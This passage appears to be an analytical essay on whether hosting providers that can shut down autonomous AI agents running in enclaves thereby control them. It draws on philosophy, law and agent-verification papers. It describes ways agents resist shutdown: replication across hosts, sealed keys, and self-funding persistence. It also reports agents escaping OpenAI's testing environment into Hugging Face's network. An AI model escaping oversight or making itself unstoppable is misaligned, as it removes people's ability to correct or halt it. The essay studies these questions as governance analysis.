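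Researchers disagree about how autonomous agents already are. Hu and Rong (2026), in *Sovereign Agents*, write that agents on decentralised infrastructure are "beginning to exhibit" persistence that nobody can override. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) defines its subject as AI systems that can pay for and extend their own operation without human involvement, and calls them a "near-term possibility". The second assessment fits Spore.fun better because, although its agents earned money, rented servers and created offspring, their developers repaired the launch process and kept a kill switch.

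Even the most ambitious design, Hu and Long's proposal for an agent that carries out a dead person's wishes indefinitely, plans for a host that stops serving. The agent would spend only its investment income and cut back its activities in stages if that income fell. If its operator disappeared, the agent would become dormant. Anyone could then restart it by proving that they had its memories and presenting a new attestation, and would earn a reward that rises over time. So far, Hu and Long's platform only lets people draft such wills and test them in a simulation. It has not activated any of these agents, so the restart procedure has not been used on a live one.

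## Whether the power to shut down is control

Phala's team could stop any Spore.fun agent, but that alone doesn't settle whether the team controlled the agents. People use "control" for at least three powers. A host might choose what an agent does, prevent it from acting at all, or influence its conduct by threatening to stop it. A landlord who locks a shop for the day doesn't choose what the shop sells, although a tenant who fears being locked out might sell different things. No experiment can decide which of these powers counts as control. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued about the question, and lawmakers have had to make similar distinctions for companies, money and websites.

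### Directing an agent that the host cannot read

A host that can neither read nor alter the payment agent can't make it pay a new supplier, change an amount or sign anything. But the host can still influence some decisions. For example, if the agent picks a supplier at random, the host can keep restarting it until it picks the supplier the host prefers.

*VET Your Agent* deals mainly with this kind of influence. Developers have impersonated their own agents for financial gain, and the paper presents a way for outsiders to check that an output came from the agent. It distinguishes authentication from host-independent autonomy. Authentication means that an output matches the agent's declared model, instructions and tools. Host-independent autonomy also requires that the host cannot significantly influence the agent's decisions covertly, such as by suppressing outputs or manipulating their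 timing. The paper achieves authentication and describes host-independent autonomy as a goal.

The trading agent VeriTrade collects market data, asks a Claude model for a decision, and attaches a proof to each trade. A third party called a notary takes part in the encrypted connection to the model's provider, so the host cannot invent the model's answer. But suppose the agent decides to buy a token at nine and to sell it at ten. The host can send the first order with its proof and discard the second. The agent then still holds a token it decided to sell, even though every proof that anyone sees is genuine. The host could also present an old proof later, because the scheme does not yet establish how recent a decision is.

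Blocking individual actions gives a host limited power to direct the agent. If an agent sends ten orders in a day and the host can recognise and block each one, the host can choose among 1,024 combinations of orders to let through, but it can't add an order of its own. The host has less influence if it can't tell the orders apart, and more if later decisions depend on earlier ones, because blocking the nine o'clock order changes what the agent has to decide at ten.

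*VET Your Agent* does not guarantee that the agent will keep running, and its assurances cover only results that eventually get out. Under its definition of autonomy, a permanent shutdown may do less damage than a one-minute delay that changes a trade, because a stopped agent makes no decisions for the host to influence. Similarly, someone who locks a judge out of the courtroom prevents a ruling but does not decide what the ruling will be.

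### Preventing an agent from acting

Allen and colleagues treat the power to shut an agent down as a form of human control, so a wallet alone does not give an agent execution autonomy in their sense. They say the wallet provides automation, meaning the agent can make payments without a person approving each one, and note that conventional financial systems can offer this too.

Execution autonomy requires resistance to tampering, censorship and shutdown, but an enclave on a single server protects an agent only from tampering. The agent is much less exposed than an ordinary cloud program but still depends entirely on its host, so a yes-or-no answer about its autonomy would hide one of these facts.

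Whether a veto amounts to control also depends on what alternatives the agent has. An electricity company can close a bakery by cutting its power, but hardly anyone would say it controls the bakery. A defender of the survey's view could answer that the baker can buy a generator, complain or sue during the power cut. An agent on a single server can do nothing while it is off, so somebody else has to act for it. If a second host is ready to take over, the agent's position is much closer to the bakery's.

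*Sovereign Agents*, by Hu and Rong, builds a scale around such alternatives. It defines sovereignty as the "practical absence of unilateral override power" over a system's continued existence. Hu and Rong call this negative sovereignty because it involves no legitimate authority and no power to command anyone. Sovereignty in this sense is separate from autonomy. A cloud agent that acts without supervision is autonomous, but it isn't sovereign if its operator can shut it down. A rigid program on a blockchain has little autonomy, yet it is sovereign because nobody can stop it.

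The scale measures what Hu and Rong call infrastructural hardness, the degree to which the underlying technology resists intervention by a single party. Hardness increases if the program runs on many machines in different places, if the agent alone holds its keys, and if no single party can change the code or the network's rules. It also increases if the agent can pay for its operation without depending on a single provider. Earlier design choices also affect hardness because they limit later changes.

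Hu and Rong give no formula for combining these properties. They write that an agent inherits protection from every layer beneath it but remains vulnerable to a failure at any layer. If the agent needs every layer, the weakest one matters most. A simple measure would be the smallest number of parties that could stop the agent by refusing to serve it. For seven copies of the payment agent that need a quorum of four, that number is four hosts, but it falls to one if all seven copies use the same model provider. Adding a second model provider would then raise it to two, while adding ten more hosts would not change it.

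By this measure, Spore.fun scores one, because a single company ran its agents' servers. Hu and Rong nonetheless place it near the top of their scale. They state that even its developers could not terminate an agent, although their earlier case study had reported a kill switch. They also argue that the operator of a machine with an enclave can't comply with orders about content it can't see. That is true of an order to block one kind of message, but the operator can still obey an order to switch off the machine.

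Hu and Rong discuss the political scientist Stephen Krasner's distinction between authority, which is a recognised right to do something, and control, which can rest on force or technical means alone. A host that has agreed to give 30 days' notice but shuts the agent down on the second day exercises control without authority. A court can also have authority without control, if it orders a shutdown but can't find any of the machines.

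*Is Decentralized AI Governable?* (Hu and Rong, 2026) looks at the same problem from a regulator's position. It describes an accountability gap, where nobody can identify a responsible person, and an incapacitation gap, where the identified people can't change or stop the system. Its main example of an incapacitation gap is Tornado Cash, a set of contracts on the Ethereum blockchain that mixes users' cryptocurrency to hide who paid whom. In 2024, a court sentenced its co-founder Alexey Pertsev to more than five years in prison for money laundering, but the contracts kept running. Sanctions did sharply reduce transaction volume, because companies that handled Tornado Cash users' money complied.

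Tornado Cash is only an analogy for an enclave agent, because its contracts can run on every machine that fully processes Ethereum's transactions, whereas the payment agent may run on one server. If the authorities find only the agent's deployer, who has no copy of the key and no access to the server, they face an incapacitation gap. Hu and Rong describe agents in enclaves on open hosting markets as having no kill switch, but each host can still switch off its own machine. The gap therefore exists only if nobody can find the host or if another machine takes over.

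| Account | Question it raises | Payment agent on one host | Payment agent on seven independent hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen and colleagues | Does it resist tampering, censorship and shutdown? | Only tampering | All three, unless four hosts cooperate |
| Hu and Rong, *Sovereign Agents* | Can one party end it? | Yes | Not unless one party supplies something else it needs |
| *VET Your Agent* | Can a host forge its outputs or covertly influence its decisions? | It can't forge them but can influence some decisions | A single host has much less influence |
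| Hu and Rong, *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* | Can the people whom authorities identify stop it? | The host can, the deployer can't | Any four hosts can |

### What a host can get by threatening

A host may gain more from threatening to stop an agent than from stopping it. Suppose an agent earns $1,000 a day after paying its costs, and its host threatens to switch it off unless it hands over an extra sum, D. The deployer can move the agent to another host. Moving takes two days, during which the agent earns nothing, and costs $300. Over the next T days, where T is at least two, the agent keeps

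1,000T − D if it pays, and

1,000(T − 2) − 300 if it refuses and moves.

Paying is the better choice as long as D is less than 2 × $1,000 + $300, or $2,300. The host can therefore collect up to that amount without learning any secrets or changing any code.

This assumes that the agent's program tries to keep as much money as possible, that the new host is as good as the old one, and that the old host makes one demand and keeps its word. Other conditions change the ceiling:

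| Agent's situation | Most it would pay | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Moving takes two days and $300 | $2,300 | Two days' earnings plus the cost of moving |
| Moving takes half a day and $300 | $800 | The interruption costs only $500 |
| It can't move and has 90 days of work left | $90,000 | A shutdown would end all its earnings |
| Its program never pays more than the agreed rent | $0 | The threat has no effect on its choice |

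If the agent expects another demand the next day, paying the first one gains it little, because it would lose that payment and still face the $2,300 cost of leaving. However, it might pay to get time to prepare. If a one-day delay let the deployer cut the interruption to half a day, leaving would cost $800 instead of $2,300, so the delay would be worth $1,500.

*Self-Sovereign Agent* describes agents that earn enough to cover their costs but remain tied to one host or account. It notes that shutting down such an agent's server can disable it no matter how much money it has. The paper counts an agent as self-funding if its expected revenue at least equals its operating costs, which include the model, outside tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. Suppose the agent takes in $1,400 a day and has ordinary costs of $400. If it can't move to another host, its current host can demand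 the remaining $1,000 every day, and the agent will still count as self-funding because it breaks even.

A host can't take more at once than the agent has. An agent with $20,000 in its wallet can't pay $90,000 immediately, though the host could take the money in instalments.

A host has little to gain by threatening to shut down an agent that cannot pay more than the agreed rent. The host can read the published program before launching it and see that a threat won't work. Carrying out the threat would cost the host its rent and perhaps a bond. This restriction is harder to guarantee when a language model decides how the agent spends money, because a persuasive message might cause the model to pay more. A fixed limit outside the model is more dependable. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes key services such as Turnkey, in which an isolated signer approves a transaction only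 if it satisfies a set policy.

Refusing to pay doesn't protect the agent from a host that wants to shut it down, for instance because a rival has offered the host money to do so. A host with hundreds of similar customers might also carry out one threat to frighten the others. The host could also demand payment from the supplier or the deployer, who may have plenty to lose from a shutdown and can pay from their own accounts even if the agent's program doesn't allow it to pay.

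Threats can also change an agent's decisions. Suppose the host owns shares in supplier A, whose goods would cost the agent $1,500 more than supplier B's. Moving to another host would cost more than that, so an agent that compares costs will comply if the host demands that it buy from A. The host has then directed a purchase that the enclave was supposed to prevent it from influencing. Such threats work only for conduct the host can observe. It can look for a payment to A on a public blockchain, but it can't check whether the agent assessed an invoice honestly inside the enclave.

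A host can also use the threat of shutdown legitimately to prevent harm, for example by telling an agent to stop sending spam or lose its server. An agent that ignores every threat will ignore this one too. A deployer could write a program that responds to only some demands, but the program would then need a way to tell an extortionist from a host acting on a valid complaint. The sum at stake and the host's technical power may be the same in both cases. The host's authority, in Krasner's sense, is different, and the agent would have to judge it from evidence such as a contract or a signed court order.

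### A power that nobody uses

A host may never make a threat. The philosopher Philip Pettit argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that a power to interfere can make someone unfree even if its holder never uses it. On this view, one person dominates another by having the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in certain choices the other could make. Pettit's best-known example is an enslaved person whose kindly master never interferes. The slave still acts only with the master's permission, which the master could withdraw at any moment.

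Interference counts as arbitrary when those it affects have no effective check on it. Suppose two hosts have each run agents for five years without stopping one. The first can end any rental immediately for any reason. The second must give notice and reasons, and customers can appeal to an independent body that can enforce its decisions. The two hosts have the same record of interference, but Pettit's view implies that the first dominates its customers and the second does so much less, if at all.

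Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend a rival account of freedom as the absence of interference, object that what matters is how likely interference is. On their account, unlikely interference takes away very little freedom and likely interference already counts as a loss, so they see no need for a separate idea of domination. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each day that a reputable host will stop the $1,000-a-day agent without cause and force it to move. On a purely probabilistic view, the owner's problem is just the expected loss of $2,300 ÷ 10,000, or 23 cents a day.

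Pettit replies that interference may be unlikely only because the weaker party has learned to please the stronger one. For example, an agent that refuses all work from its host's competitors may be very safe from shutdown. Carter and Kramer can answer that their account also counts this agent as less free, because it can't both serve those competitors and keep its server. The two sides still disagree about a host that would tolerate anything its customers did but could change its mind.

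Another objection, from Thomas Simpson, is that a large enough group of people could always join together to interfere with anyone. If that possibility is enough for domination, nobody can escape it. Any four hosts could stop the seven-host payment agent, and adding hosts would only raise the number that must cooperate. Defenders of Pettit answer that people who have not organised don't yet hold a shared power over anyone. On this view, replication has some value, but less if the four hosts belong to one trade association or take orders from one government.

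Pettit's theory is about people. Applying it to the agent itself is an analogy that depends on whether a program makes choices that matter in the sense the theory requires. The theory applies more directly to the deployer and the supplier, whose plans depend on the host's goodwill. Hu and Rong use it in this social sense when they argue that nobody should gain arbitrary power over others by controlling the technical systems on which agents run. They include powerful machine operators among those who could gain such power.

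### How laws on companies, money and hosting draw the line

European merger law has detailed rules about vetoes because the European Commission has to decide when one company has gained control of another. The Commission's notice in the Official Journal of the European Union (2008) defines control as the possibility of exercising decisive influence. The possibility must be effective, but the influence need not have been used, which is close to Pettit's position. A shareholder can have "negative sole control" if it alone can block a company's strategic decisions but not impose them. This typically happens when one shareholder owns half of a company and several others divide the rest. Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, still describes the rule this way.

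A veto over the budget, the business plan, major investments or the appointment of senior managers can give a shareholder joint control. A veto over selling the business or winding it up does not, because investors normally have such rights to protect their money.

The payment agent's host differs from that investor, who can prevent a winding-up but can't cause one. Still, both powers concern whether the business continues to exist, not how it is run. A host that can recognise and block particular payments has something closer to a veto over investments, so blocking payments selectively could bring it nearer to the legal idea of control than switching off the machine would.

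The notice in the Official Journal of the European Union also recognises control through economic dependence. In exceptional circumstances, a supplier may gain decisive influence over a company through very important long-term supply contracts or credit, combined with structural links between the two. An ordinary monthly server rental would fall well short of this. An agent whose only key is sealed to one machine depends far more on its host, but the host might still have no structural link to it. These comparisons are analogies, since an agent is not a company. According to the notice, tax, media and other laws may also define control differently.

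US rules on cryptocurrency are closer to the payment agent's case because they concern power over money. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that combats money laundering, issued guidance in May 2019 that CryptoSlate's *FinCEN 2019 Convertible Virtual Currency Guidance* lists as still active. A wallet company that counts as a money transmitter has to register and keep records. To decide whether a company is a money transmitter, FinCEN considers who owns the money, where it is held, whether the owner deals directly with the payment system, and whether the company has "total independent control" over the money.

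Some wallets require two keys for every payment, one held by the owner and one by a company. The company can block a payment by refusing to sign, but FinCEN does not treat it as a money transmitter if its role goes no further. The payment agent's host has even less power over the funds, because it can block payments but has no key. Under FinCEN's test, the host lacks total independent control, as does a deployer who kept no copy of the key. The people who approve code for a key-release service might have that control collectively, since they could approve a program that gives them the key. US regulations also exclude businesses that only provide the communication or network access a money transmitter uses. The two-key comparison is an analogy for a company that merely rents out servers, but FinCEN's test could apply directly if the company also runs the agent's wallet service.

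The EU's Digital Services Act (2022) applies most directly to hosts, since it covers companies that store information for customers, including cloud providers. A host is not liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, as long as it quickly removes or blocks the content once it finds out. It has no general duty to monitor its customers. The protection from liability does not apply if the customer acts under the host's authority or control. The power to close a customer's account can't by itself be control under the Act, because every hosting company has that power and so none would be protected.

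Under this Act, the ability to stop a customer gives a host a duty to respond to what it learns, but does not make the host responsible for everything the customer does. The developer who told Hu and colleagues that controlling an agent's "liveliness" made their team liable took a broader view of liability, though that team had other ties to its project and other laws may apply.

An enclave makes it harder for the host to carry out its duty proportionately. The host can remove a reported illegal image from an ordinary website, but if an agent sends the image from encrypted memory, the host may have to either stop the whole agent or leave the image available. When a host suspends a service over illegal content or a breach of its terms, the Act generally requires it to give the customer reasons, but only if it has the customer's contact details. An anonymous deployer might therefore never learn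 why the agent stopped.

### Host shutdown as a public safeguard

The argument for keeping the host's power to shut agents down is that it works when other forms of control have failed. An essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional describes how agents broke out of OpenAI's internal testing environment, reached the internet and entered the network of Hugging Face, another AI company, without any human knowing. The essay calls the agents rogue but not sovereign, because their models were still running on OpenAI's machines, which someone could have unplugged as a last resort.

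That incident did not involve an enclave, and OpenAI was both developer and host. But the argument also applies to enclaves, whose hosts can act when the deployer is anonymous, has lost interest or has no way into the program. Acting quickly also matters. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* argues that services holding agents' keys need ways to revoke and replace keys and to stop signing, because late detection does more harm when agents act autonomously. For example, an agent that makes 100 wrong payments an hour will make 800 if nobody notices for eight hours.

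The main weakness of the power to shut down is that the host can't see what an agent is doing inside the enclave, so it has to rely on complaints and traffic patterns. Suppose ten of 1,000 agents are harmful, and complaints lead hosts to stop nine of those ten and, by mistake, 5 per cent of the harmless ones. That is about 50 harmless agents, so roughly five out of every six shutdowns would be mistakes. Hosts would make fewer mistakes if they could inspect their customers' programs, but enclaves exist to prevent that inspection.

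A mistaken shutdown may also be permanent if the host wipes a machine that holds the agent's only key. It also harms people who relied on the agent, such as a supplier who did nothing wrong but doesn't get paid.

A host can use its power to shut down agents for purposes other than protecting the public. A host that can stop a fraudulent agent can also demand $2,300 from an honest one or take a rival's money to shut it down. Governments can use a few large cloud companies to silence agents they dislike, and a company may cut off a customer because it has misread the law. Under EU merger law, a state's powers as a public authority do not count as control over a company if they only protect the public interest and have neither the aim nor the effect of giving the state decisive influence over the company's activity. A host's power to shut down agents could meet a similar standard if the host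 used it only to prevent harm, but the technology does not restrict it to that use.

Shutdown also works least well against agents that have prepared for it. *Self-Sovereign Agent* argues that centralised control affects how common persistent agents are but can't prevent them from existing. Hyperdimensional predicts that agents with no single point of shutdown are inevitable. It opposes a blanket ban on them, arguing that this would push lawful agents into crime, and proposes lasting identifiers so that businesses can refuse to deal with agents that break the law.

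If these predictions are right, host shutdown will mostly affect agents that stay with one host, many of them harmless. That is a reason not to rely on shutdown alone, but it is still useful if it makes harmful agents rarer. Sanctions on Tornado Cash greatly reduced its use, even though its contracts kept running.

More selective tools, such as signing policies, would cause less damage than a shutdown. *Self-Sovereign Agent* suggests allowing an agent's funds to be frozen or seized and requiring it to carry insurance or post a bond, while people who enable or profit from its deployment remain liable. It also notes that nobody can disable a cryptographic wallet at the protocol level. A freeze would therefore have to go through the exchanges and shops where the agent spends its money. Somebody also has to set up signing policies and insurance before anything goes wrong, whereas a host can switch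 off a server even if the deployer made no preparations.

The switch is therefore worth keeping as a last resort, with limits on its use. Hu and Rong argue that people who govern through technical systems need legitimate authority, and that others must be able to understand and challenge their actions. For hosts, this could mean publishing the grounds for a shutdown, recording who ordered it, preserving the agent's encrypted data and giving somebody a right to appeal on its behalf. In ordinary disputes, hosts could be required to give notice, as on Akash, with an exception for emergencies.

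An emergency halt could also expire unless an independent reviewer extended it. The time limit would affect whether customers stayed. For the agent that earns $1,000 a day, waiting out a two-day halt costs $2,000, less than the $2,300 cost of leaving. A three-day halt costs $3,000, so a deployer who expected one would do better to move the agent immediately, possibly to a host that doesn't review complaints.
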